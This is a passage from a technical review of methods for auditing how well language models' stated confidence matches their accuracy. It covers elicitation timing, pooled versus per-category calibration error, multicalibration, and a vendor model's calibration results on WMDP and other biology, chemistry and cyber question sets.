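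The wording of the request matters too, at least for some models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave four OpenAI models simple maths problems. One of them, o3, got 97% right but stated an average confidence of 84%. When the prompt also asked it to explain its confidence score, its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error, a root-mean-square version of ECE, fell from 24% to 9%, although it didn't give the explanation. The other three models' calibration errors stayed the same.

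Giving a model a role can also change the confidence it states. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although accuracy was similar. A prompt that begins "You are an expert virologist" could therefore make a model look more overconfident than a plain question would.

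Models also express doubt in words such as "probably". To convert these words to a figure, the auditor needs either a table that assigns a value to each phrase or a second model that rates how confident the answer sounds, as in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). The second model's rating comes closest to what a reader perceives, but it adds that model's errors to those of the first.

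### Asking before or after the answer

Confidence before the answer and confidence after it are different quantities. *CALIBER* (2026) writes them as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{question}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{right} \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer})$$

A model's correct confidence depends on whether it is asked before or after it answers. Suppose two-thirds of its attempts at a question end in an answer with a 95% chance of being right, and the other third end in a guess with a 20% chance. Before answering, its confidence should be ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.7. Afterwards, it should be 0.95 or 0.2, depending on the attempt. All three figures are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor comparing models has to ask every model at the same point. Asking beforehand saves compute, because software can use the figure to send a question elsewhere without generating an answer first.

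In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. Asking afterwards usually improved calibration, mostly by a modest amount.

| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
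| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

When Sonnet gave its confidence before working through the maths problems, that confidence did no better than chance at separating those it would get right from those it would get wrong. The timing made little difference on factual questions, which most WMDP questions resemble more closely. The ECE values are probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the sample.

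Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they reduced overconfidence without asking for an answer. They showed models ten questions at once and asked how many the models could answer correctly. On expert-level biology, this cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.20 to 0.10 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.40 to 0.10, compared with asking for an answer and a confidence figure together. But on college biology, where the models got roughly nine in ten questions right, Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.17. The method apparently lowers confidence in general, which helps only when confidence was too high. A count out of ten also gives no confidence for any single question, so users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

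### Agreement among sampled answers

The auditor can send the same question several times, with the model's random sampling switched on, and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence figure. This needs only ordinary access, but ten samples cost ten times as much as one. For written answers, another model usually has to judge which replies mean the same thing.

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are. That is a good guide to accuracy only if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A model that learned a misconception in training will repeat it every time and appear fully confident. (A later section uses repetition differently, to test whether answers are stable.)

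In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers collected by participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often, and the model was slightly more accurate. Both models date from 2025, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, gave results in the same direction.

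### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, often by rewarding responses that people or programs rate highly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Base models were well calibrated, but post-training with reinforcement learning systematically broke that calibration, as did reasoning step by step before answering. They theorize that a base model is calibrated when it can easily predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

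Post-training may cause this damage by concentrating probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding suggests this explanation but does not test it. According to studies cited in *Position* (2026), post-training can also make stated confidence less reliable.

Reasoning can also improve calibration in post-trained models. In Ding's data, step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of gpt-4.1-mini's agreement from 0.30 to 0.22. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, although part of that improvement may come from better accuracy. An auditor should therefore test the released model with the reasoning settings people will use. Results from the base model or an earlier stage of training may not apply.

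### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang made the broadest recent comparison, testing 24 methods that need only a model's text. For the methods that ask the model to express confidence, the table shows their averages over four models and three sets of open questions. When they sampled five answers, they grouped them by meaning, averaged the confidence within each group and chose the group with the highest average.

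| What the model provides | ECE, one reply | AUROC, one reply | ECE, five samples | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, an answer and a percentage | 0.235 | 0.72 | 0.121 | 0.81 |
| Two best guesses with percentages | 0.210 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.82 |
| Several candidates, with percentages that sum to 100 | 0.141 | 0.77 | 0.086 | 0.83 |
| Phrases such as "not very sure", converted to numbers | 0.254 | 0.70 | 0.146 | 0.79 |

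No method was best in every case, but asking for percentages over several candidates improves calibration considerably and makes the reply only slightly longer. Sampling helps on average but can hurt when a model is already accurate and well calibrated. On one set of easy questions, GPT-5-mini's ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.108 with five samples, because an occasional stray answer lowered its confidence.

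Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the probability the model gave to "True" on 50 science questions. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.39, but the sample was too small to rank them. Combining all three lowered the ECE to 0.13.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a classifier to predict from them whether an answer will be right. Kale did this with simple classifiers on five open models. On factual and logic questions, the classifiers' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 to 0.20 lower than that of the models' stated confidence. However, the classifiers need labelled examples, and they detect information inside the model that a user who reads its answers may never see.

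### Jev's confidence field

Jev returns option probabilities and a separate number labelled confidence. Before scoring anything, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares worked out what that number was by computing several candidate definitions from the option probabilities and counting how many of the 6,020 records each one matched.

| Candidate definition | Records matched |
|---|---|
| Top probability, rescaled for the number of options | 97.9% |
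| Difference between the two largest probabilities | 31.0% |
| Top probability | 28.0% |
| Normalised entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are | 20.7% |

For a top probability $p_{\max}$ and $n$ options, the rescaled version is

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

A record counted as a match when the formula and the field were within 0.015 of each other, which is about the largest gap rounding can produce. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so each can be off by up to 0.005. On a two-option question the formula doubles that error, and rounding the field would add up to another 0.005. Rounding doesn't explain the 2.1% of records, about 126, that fall outside this range.

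The wrong definitions match so many records because they give nearly the same value as the right one when the model is almost certain. The field is lower than the top probability by $(1 - p_{\max})/(n-1)$, and with four options this gap is less than 0.015 once the top probability exceeds 0.955. An auditor trying to work out how an unknown field is defined should therefore look at the answers where the model is uncertain.

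The formula is the same adjustment for chance that turns accuracy into lift. It gives 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty, so the field is not the probability that the answer is right. On a four-option question, a top probability of 0.5 becomes

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.33$$

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0 with two options and 0.44 with ten. If the model is calibrated, half of the four-option answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.5 are right, but an auditor who used the field as the model's confidence would conclude that the model was underconfident by 0.17.

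Across all the questions, Jev's ECE is 0.034 when computed from the top probability and 0.091 when computed from the field. Using the field would have almost tripled the reported miscalibration for the same answers. AUROC would not have revealed the mistake, because the rescaling doesn't change how answers are ranked among questions with the same number of options. The auditors tried four signals, including the field, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.006.

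The mistake would also affect customers. The refund example has two options, so a program that compared the field with the 85% threshold would act only when the top probability exceeded 0.925. It would therefore send more cases to staff than the shop intended. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares reported the field's meaning to TypeSafe as a documentation issue.

### Checks before computing any score

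If a vendor's confidence field ever falls below 0.25 on a four-option question, it can't be the top probability. If the vendor returns a probability for every option, the auditor should also check that they sum to about 1 and repeat the comparison of definitions separately for each number of options. Rounding hides differences near the top of the scale. With two decimals, a reported 1.00 covers everything from 0.995 up, so expected error rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000 look the same.

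An auditor using stated confidence should read a sample of replies by hand. A reply of "1" could mean 1% or certainty. Kale's program takes the first valid percentage in the reply, which works only if the model mentions no other percentage before its confidence figure. Some replies contain no usable figure, as happened on 11 of 50 questions in Ding's small comparison. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace refusals and unreadable replies with a random answer at 25% confidence. This removes the advantage of refusing hard questions but adds artificial, well-calibrated guesses to the results.

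The confidence figure and the mark must also refer to the same answer. An auditor who uses repeated sampling can easily get this wrong by marking the majority answer but taking the stated confidence from a single reply. The auditor should also record the full prompt, the confidence scale, the sampling settings and the exact model version. The course participants in Ding's study had not logged their model versions, so Ding had to rerun the main comparison on 48 questions to check that the result held for a known version.

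## Why a good overall score can hide an overconfident category

If a model is overconfident on cyber questions and slightly underconfident on everything else, the errors can offset each other and leave the pooled ECE close to zero. Someone who asks only about cyber still gets overconfident answers.

### The pooling inequality

Suppose an auditor divides $n$ answers into categories, with $n_k$ answers in category $k$, and uses the same confidence bins for all of them. For each category and bin, let $D_{kb}$ be the total of confidence minus outcome:

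$$D_{kb} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{category } k,\ \text{bin } b} (p_i - y_i)$$

As with the signed gap, a positive total means overconfidence. The ECE of a single category adds up the absolute values of its totals:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_b |D_{kb}|$$

In the pooled ECE, the categories are added together inside each bin first, and the absolute value comes afterwards:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_k D_{kb}\Bigr|$$

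The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With totals of 3 and −2, for example, the first is 1 and the second is 5. Applying this to every bin gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_b\sum_k |D_{kb}| \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_k$$

The right-hand side is the mean of the category ECEs, weighted by category size. The two sides are equal when no bin contains both an overconfident category and an underconfident one. Since the worst category's ECE is at least as large as the mean, the pooled ECE cannot exceed it. The proof requires all categories to use the same bins, so it fails if the auditor draws new bins for each category.

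Small categories also have higher noise floors, so a category's ECE can exceed the pooled ECE through noise alone. The auditor needs to compare it with that category's own floor before treating it as evidence of miscalibration.

### A model with a pooled ECE of zero

A model answers 900 general questions and 100 cyber questions, always with a confidence of 0.80.

| Category | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier |
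|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 738 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.148 |
| Cyber | 100 | 62 | 0.62 | +0.18 | 0.18 | 0.268 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

The pooled ECE is zero, even though the size-weighted mean of the category ECEs is 0.036 and the model is overconfident by 0.18 on cyber questions. The pooled signed gap is also zero, and the pooled Brier score is the same as that of a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.80, so neither measure reveals the problem.

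The cyber result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model were calibrated on those questions, its accuracy on 100 of them would vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so 0.62 is 4.5 standard deviations too low. The general result is only 1.5 standard deviations from 0.80, which is not enough to suggest miscalibration.

Small categories are the easiest to hide. If a category makes up a share $w$ of the questions and is overconfident by $g$, the rest of the questions cancel it when they are underconfident by

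$$\frac{w\,g}{1-w}$$

A large pool dilutes a small category's error even when no errors cancel out. A category with 1% of the questions and a gap of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to the pooled ECE. If the model in the table were perfectly calibrated on the general questions, its pooled ECE would be only 0.018.

Michael and colleagues found that models were consistently underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, two question sets at which they excelled, and that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. If an audit mixes easy general questions with hard specialist ones, underconfidence on the easy questions could therefore cancel out overconfidence on the hard ones in the overall score.

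### How pooling inflates AUROC

Pooling can also exaggerate how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones, and gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.9 and every hard answer 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated on both sets. Within each set, all the confidence figures are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the sets raises the AUROC to about 0.81, because the easy questions have both higher confidence and more right answers.

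Together the datasets contain 120 right and 80 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 pairs, the right answer comes from the easy dataset and the wrong answer from the hard one, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 300 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The remaining 3,000 pairs come from within one dataset, so their confidence is tied and each counts as half. The pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81, although the confidence figures only distinguish the easy dataset from the hard one. Jev's pooled AUROC of 0.820 therefore doesn't show, by itself, that its confidence is informative within any one subject.

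*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose two members come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.31, the within-group value is 0.5, and the between-group value is 0.95. With more groups, $\lambda$ tends to be smaller, so the pooled figure depends less on the within-group values.

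Researchers have measured the effect by having models attempt each question or task several times and treating those attempts as a group. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a confidence score based on token scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 among attempts at the same question. On average, 99% of the pairs used to calculate the pooled figure compared different questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes a predictor that was given each task's difficulty but no information about the current attempt. Its AUROC was 0.945 when pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

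A subject such as cyber contains both easy and hard questions, so AUROC should usually fall less within subjects than among questions of equal difficulty. Stated confidence also carries some information beyond difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only questions with identical difficulty scores and still found an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. The same calculation works equally well for subjects. An auditor computes AUROC within each subject that has both right and wrong answers, then averages the results, weighting each subject by its number of right–wrong pairs.

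An average can hide a category in which confidence tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) used agreement among sampled answers to measure confidence in Gemini's answers. AUROC was 0.72 on visual questions but 0.45 on audio ones, so wrong audio answers tended to have more agreement than right ones. The average over four kinds of question was 0.59.

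Whether the pooled AUROC is misleading depends on which questions the model will receive. If they cover a mixture of easy and hard subjects, it is useful for the model's confidence to reflect which subjects are hard. A team that asks only cyber questions needs the AUROC for cyber.

### Why recalibrating on confidence alone cannot fix this

Recalibration methods usually use labelled answers to learn a rule that replaces each confidence figure with a better one. If the rule uses only the confidence figure, two answers with the same confidence always receive the same replacement. In the example with 1,000 answers, every 0.80 becomes a new number $r$. The correct value is 0.82 for the general questions and 0.62 for the cyber questions, so the distances from $r$ to these two values add up to at least 0.20, whatever $r$ is. A rule that minimises the pooled error leaves every figure at 0.80.

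Recalibration can make the pooled score misleading. Suppose the model had originally reported 0.95 confidence for every answer. It would have been overconfident by 0.13 on the general questions and by 0.33 on the cyber questions, and the pooled ECE would have been 0.15, the weighted mean of those two gaps. Lowering every confidence figure to 0.80 only reduces the cyber gap to 0.18, but it reduces the pooled ECE to zero.

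Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found this pattern in a neural network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before recalibration, the network was overconfident at every age, and its calibration error was 0.207 whether they grouped people by confidence (the expected calibration error, or ECE) or by age. Recalibrating on confidence alone cut the ECE to 0.017 but left the error by age at 0.096, because the network was now overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident for the rest. A method that also used age reduced the error by age to 0.021 without raising the ECE.

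Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method for neural networks, has the same limitation because it uses one number, the temperature, for every subject. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by that number before converting them to probabilities. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested temperature scaling on microscope images of cells from several experiments. Using one temperature for all the images lowered an image classifier's average ECE per experiment from 0.262 to 0.098, while predicting a temperature for each image lowered it to 0.029. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) tested language models that, like Jev, return option probabilities in a single pass. A single temperature lowered the pooled ECE but raised the ECE in some domains.

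### Scores by category

The direct remedy is to calculate the signed gap, ECE and AUROC separately for each category. Existing methods are sufficient if each category has enough questions. At a confidence of 0.80, the signed gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08 with 100 questions and 0.04 with 400.

An auditor who wants a single summary can average the domain ECEs without weighting them by size, as Yu and colleagues do. In the example with 1,000 answers, this gives 0.10, compared with a pooled ECE of zero, because the 100 cyber questions count as much as the 900 general ones. However, equal weighting also gives the noisy ECE of a very small category as much influence as any other.

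The auditor must assign each question to a category without using its correct answer. Otherwise, even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated. Suppose a content filter labels 100 messages harmful, each with a confidence of 0.7, and 70 of them are harmful. The filter is calibrated on these messages. But if the auditor separates the harmful messages from the harmless ones, the filter is right on all of the first group and wrong on all of the second. It then appears underconfident by 0.3 on the harmful messages and overconfident by 0.7 on the harmless ones.

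This affects a result in *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. The model was miscalibrated overall, with a pooled ECE of 0.368, but some of the difference between the two groups comes from dividing the items by their correct label. It is safer to divide an audit by subject, question format or source.

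### Finding categories nobody has listed

A model might also become less reliable as questions get longer, or as the research they cover becomes more recent. Kelly and Smyth's variable-based calibration handles variables like these, which have no natural categories. The auditor sorts the answers by the variable, divides them into ten bins with the same number of answers, and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. A plot of confidence and accuracy against the variable then shows where the model is overconfident.

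They prove that this error can be as high as $0.5 - 1/(2K)$ for questions with $K$ options while the ECE is zero. With four options the limit is 0.375. Given equal numbers of short and long questions, a model reaches this limit if it always reports 0.625 confidence, gets every short question right and does no better than guessing on the long ones. Such extremes are rare in practice. In a model that predicted heart disease, the error by patient age was 0.020 and the ECE was 0.007. In one that classified restaurant and shop reviews, recalibration on confidence alone already reduced the error by review length to 0.004. To use the method, an auditor must suspect the right variable and have enough labelled answers to fill the bins.

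Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, test for a badly calibrated subgroup without naming it first. The auditor uses part of the answers to train several models that predict, from features of each question, how overconfident the audited model will be. Each model then sorts the remaining answers from the most to the least overconfident, according to its predictions $\hat g_i$. For $n$ remaining answers, the test statistic for overconfidence is the highest point of a running total:

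$$T = \max_m \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat g_i\,(p_i - \delta - y_i)$$

The auditor chooses the tolerance $\delta$, the amount of overconfidence that is too small to matter. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the predictions place all the cyber questions from the example first, each cyber answer adds an average of 0.13 to the total, before weighting by $\hat g_i$. The general answers then subtract 0.07 each, so the total peaks where the cyber questions end.

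To see how high $T$ could get by chance, the auditor simulates outcomes as for the noise floor, but with probability $p_i - \delta$ of being right, and checks whether the real $T$ exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. With several prediction models, the auditor uses the largest $T$ among them in both the real and the simulated data, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. Extra models reduce statistical power only slightly, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of their number.

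On real data, Feng and colleagues found that a hospital model overestimated some patients' risk of readmission, apparently in a small subgroup, and that a classifier of toxic comments underestimated toxicity much more widely. Their test only shows whether a bad subgroup exists, though the location of the peak suggests how large it is. They say that methods that identify or correct subgroups with statistical guarantees typically need at least tens of thousands of observations, and that a yes-or-no test can work with far fewer. For written questions, the auditor must also supply numerical features, such as embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

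Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, get more detail from a learned map. They train a neural network to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then estimate the AI model's overconfidence on a new question from the errors on nearby training questions. The training penalises neighbourhoods that are too small, since the network could otherwise isolate each question and memorise whether the answer was right.

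The study applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks and evaluated the maps on held-out questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worst region's calibration error was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. All 12 models were base models, so hidden miscalibration may be more or less common in the post-trained models that people use. The map doesn't explain why a region is miscalibrated, so someone still has to read the questions to find out what they have in common.

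### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. One question can belong to "cyber", "long questions" and "questions about code". For every group and every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the group's answers with that confidence should be correct.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply this to language models. They form groups either by clustering the embeddings of the questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. The basic algorithm corrects the confidence figures step by step:

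1. Round every confidence figure to a grid.
2. For each combination of group and confidence level, multiply its share of the answers by its squared gap.
3. Find the combination with the largest product and shift its confidence figures by the gap.
4. Repeat until every group's total is below a chosen tolerance $\alpha$.

In the example with 1,000 answers, the product is 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0032 for cyber and 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0004 for general questions. The algorithm therefore starts with cyber and lowers the confidence for cyber answers from 0.80 to 0.62. But because the product includes the group's size, small groups may keep large errors. With a tolerance of 0.005, the algorithm would make no correction and the cyber gap would stay at 0.18. An auditor who cares about a small hazardous category has to set the tolerance low enough to catch errors in that category.

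The basic algorithm also tends to overfit, because some combinations contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues reduce the overfitting by correcting larger sets of answers at a time and stopping when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. The table shows the squared calibration error on some topics in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, averaged over older language models. The ordinary recalibration used confidence alone.

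| Topic | Before | Ordinary recalibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Computer science | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Ordinary recalibration produced most of the improvement, presumably because much of the miscalibration was common to all topics. Multicalibration helped further on security and computer science but made little difference on law. Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2025) provides clearer evidence for multicalibration. Standard methods calibrated confidence in the claims in model-written biographies well overall, but not within subgroups such as biographies of men or women. Multicalibration consistently improved calibration within the subgroups and preserved it overall.

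According to Feng and colleagues, multicalibration needs very large samples, more than most audits in dangerous-capability domains can collect. Detommaso and colleagues used smaller samples, but even with their improvements, the method overfit on the smallest dataset. They also warn that the guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the calibration data, not to adversarial prompts, which misusers may well write.

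### Does enough slicing always find a bad category?

An auditor who tries enough ways of dividing the questions will find an overconfident category in any model that makes mistakes. In the extreme case, each wrong answer is its own category, overconfident by the full confidence the model gave that answer. Larger categories can also produce false findings. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 5,000 questions at 0.80 confidence, and the auditor randomly divides them into 100 categories of 50. Accuracy will vary between categories with a standard deviation of about 0.057, and the worst category will typically look overconfident by about 0.14.

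The auditor can avoid this by writing down a short list of categories before seeing any results. The categories should reflect how people will use the model and the harms the audit is meant to address. The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every category on the list, including those with unremarkable results. But a fixed list can miss real problems. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found opposite errors that the dataset's division into "helpful" and "harmless" prompts did not capture.

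Discovered categories are therefore worth reporting if the auditor confirms them on fresh data. The auditor searches one half of the questions, writes down an exact rule for the suspicious category, and measures the gap once on the other half. A gap of 0.14 should shrink towards zero if it arose by chance and stay about as large if it is real. Paraphrases and questions from the same template have to stay in the same half, or the second half is not fresh. If the auditor changes the rule after seeing the second result, they need another set of questions to confirm the new rule.

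The Jev audit's ten question sets came from existing benchmarks, so the auditors did not group the questions to fit the results. But splitting the smallest set, CloningScenarios, would leave only 16 questions in each half, so confirming a suspected problem there would require new questions.

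## What audits of biology and cyber questions have found

Jev's calibration varied widely between question sets. The table lists the results Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares published for each set, ordered by accuracy. The last column gives the confident-error rate with its 95% interval.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Confident-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 85.2% | 0.036 | 0.855 | 3.9% (3–5%) |
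| WMDP-Bio-Robust | 80.1% | 0.044 | 0.823 | 6.3% (4–9%) |
| WMDP-Chem | 73.0% | 0.057 | 0.824 | 5.6% (3–10%) |
| WMDP-Cyber | 63.4% | 0.033 | 0.774 | 7.5% (6–10%) |
| SeqQA | 61.8% | 0.093 | 0.861 | 0% (0–5%) |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 0.124 | 0.620 | 7.7% (1–33%) |
| CloningScenarios | 46.9% | 0.126 | 0.671 | 50% (9–91%) |
| LitQA2 | 40.2% | 0.168 | 0.656 | 38.1% (21–59%) |
| DbQA | 39.8% | 0.086 | 0.653 | 9.1% (3–28%) |
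| SuppQA | 36.6% | 0.193 | 0.709 | 25% (7–59%) |
| All | 67.3% | 0.034 | 0.820 | not published |

### Does Jev's pooled score hide overconfidence?

The pooled ECE of 0.034 is almost as low as the best category's 0.033 and far below the worst category's 0.193. The mean of the ten category values, weighted by category size, is about 0.056. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares say the pooled figures make the model look better than it is, and that anyone using its predictions should look at the category figures instead.

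This difference of 0.022 is not evidence that overconfident categories are cancelling underconfident ones. Cancellation could produce it, as the pooling inequality shows, but so could chance, because small sets have higher noise floors. The floors in the earlier planning table have a size-weighted mean of about 0.040, compared with 0.015 for all the questions together. Those are upper limits, but they mean that even a perfectly calibrated model could show an average difference of up to 0.025.

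The individual categories are more informative. On SeqQA, DbQA and LitQA2, the ECE is about twice the noise floor, which is too much to explain by chance. SuppQA's ECE is also well above its floor of 0.12, but the evidence is weaker because there are only 82 questions. CloningScenarios has an ECE of 0.126 and a floor of 0.20, so its result is compatible with perfect calibration. The ECEs for the four WMDP sets are fairly close to their floors.

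These ECE scores don't show whether Jev was overconfident or underconfident, but they do limit how far its average confidence could exceed its accuracy on each set. That excess was at most 0.036 on WMDP's biology questions, 0.057 on chemistry and 0.033 on cyber. Jev therefore had little overconfidence on average on the sets closest to dangerous knowledge, although it could still have been much more overconfident on a narrower topic within one of them. On LitQA2 and SuppQA the limits are 0.168 and 0.193, so Jev could have been seriously overconfident on those sets.

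Pooling the ten sets inflated AUROC only modestly, to 0.82 from a within-set average of about 0.79, weighted by the number of right–wrong pairs. The cyber questions supply nearly two-thirds of those pairs, so the small sets have little effect on the average. AUROC is only 0.62 to 0.67 on ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios, LitQA2 and DbQA.

### Jev's confident errors

The clearest sign of overconfidence is on LitQA2, which asks about particular research papers that Jev could not look up. Jev was rightly unsure about most of the questions, but it gave 21 of its 199 answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 8 of those were wrong. A calibrated model would make at most about two errors on average, and its chance of making eight or more is below 1 in 1,000. This is unlikely to be bad luck, even allowing for the ten question sets that were checked.

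Those 21 answers account for only about 0.03 to 0.04 of LitQA2's ECE of 0.168. The rest comes from answers with confidence below 0.9, and the published figures don't show whether those answers were overconfident or underconfident.

SeqQA has an ECE of 0.093, almost three times the cyber figure, yet all of Jev's confident answers there were correct. The width of the interval implies roughly 65 to 80 such answers. If anything, Jev was slightly underconfident on them, by 0.1 at most. They can account for no more than about 0.013 of the ECE, so most of the miscalibration is again among the less confident answers. Ranking the sets by ECE alone would make SeqQA seem riskier than WMDP-Cyber, although Jev's confident answers were more reliable on SeqQA.

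The other high error rates are weak evidence of miscalibration because they come from so few answers. The 25% on SuppQA is two errors in eight answers, and the 50% on CloningScenarios is one error in two. A calibrated model reporting 0.9 confidence would make at least that many errors about one time in five on either set.

The WMDP samples are large enough to compare biology with cyber. Jev made about 33 errors in 848 confident biology answers and 41 in 550 confident cyber answers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Yet the two sets have almost the same ECE.

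The results are compatible because "confident" covers everything from 0.9 to 1. If Jev's confident answers averaged 0.96 in biology and 0.925 in cyber, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on both, yet its confident answers would be wrong nearly twice as often in cyber. Jev was also confident less often in cyber, where 28% of its answers reached 0.9, compared with 67% in biology. The higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that Jev is more overconfident about cyber. Still, anyone who accepts every answer at or above 0.9 will accept nearly twice the share of errors in cyber.

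### What the released records could settle

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares did not publish signed gaps, but anyone can calculate them from the released decision records. The 95% margin of error would be about 0.02 for the cyber questions and 0.07 for LitQA2, so a gap near LitQA2's upper limit of 0.168 would be distinguishable from zero. On CloningScenarios the margin would be about 0.17, which is too wide to support many conclusions.

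The mean confidence of answers given at 0.9 or above would show whether Jev's confident-error rates in biology and cyber are higher than its confidence implies. The records could also show whether Jev's confidence fell on the paraphrased biology questions, where accuracy was five points lower than on the full original set. If confidence fell by a similar amount, Jev's calibration held up on the less familiar wording. If confidence stayed the same, some of its good calibration on the original wording may come from having seen the questions in training. This comparison requires matching each paraphrase to its original, because the two sets differ in size.

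The records cannot show whether the answer keys contain errors. If specialists found that several of the 41 confident cyber answers marked wrong were right, the difference from biology could shrink or disappear.

### The hard–easy effect

Michael and colleagues found that generative models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to its main analyses in advance. The table compares five of their 11 models on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test and on SciQ, a set of science trivia questions.

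| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Logic: gap | SciQ: accuracy | SciQ: confidence | SciQ: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 88.8% | +55.1 | 91.1% | 94.5% | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 85.6% | +49.5 | 96.9% | 92.0% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4% | 71.4% | +26.0 | 96.9% | 91.7% | −5.2 |
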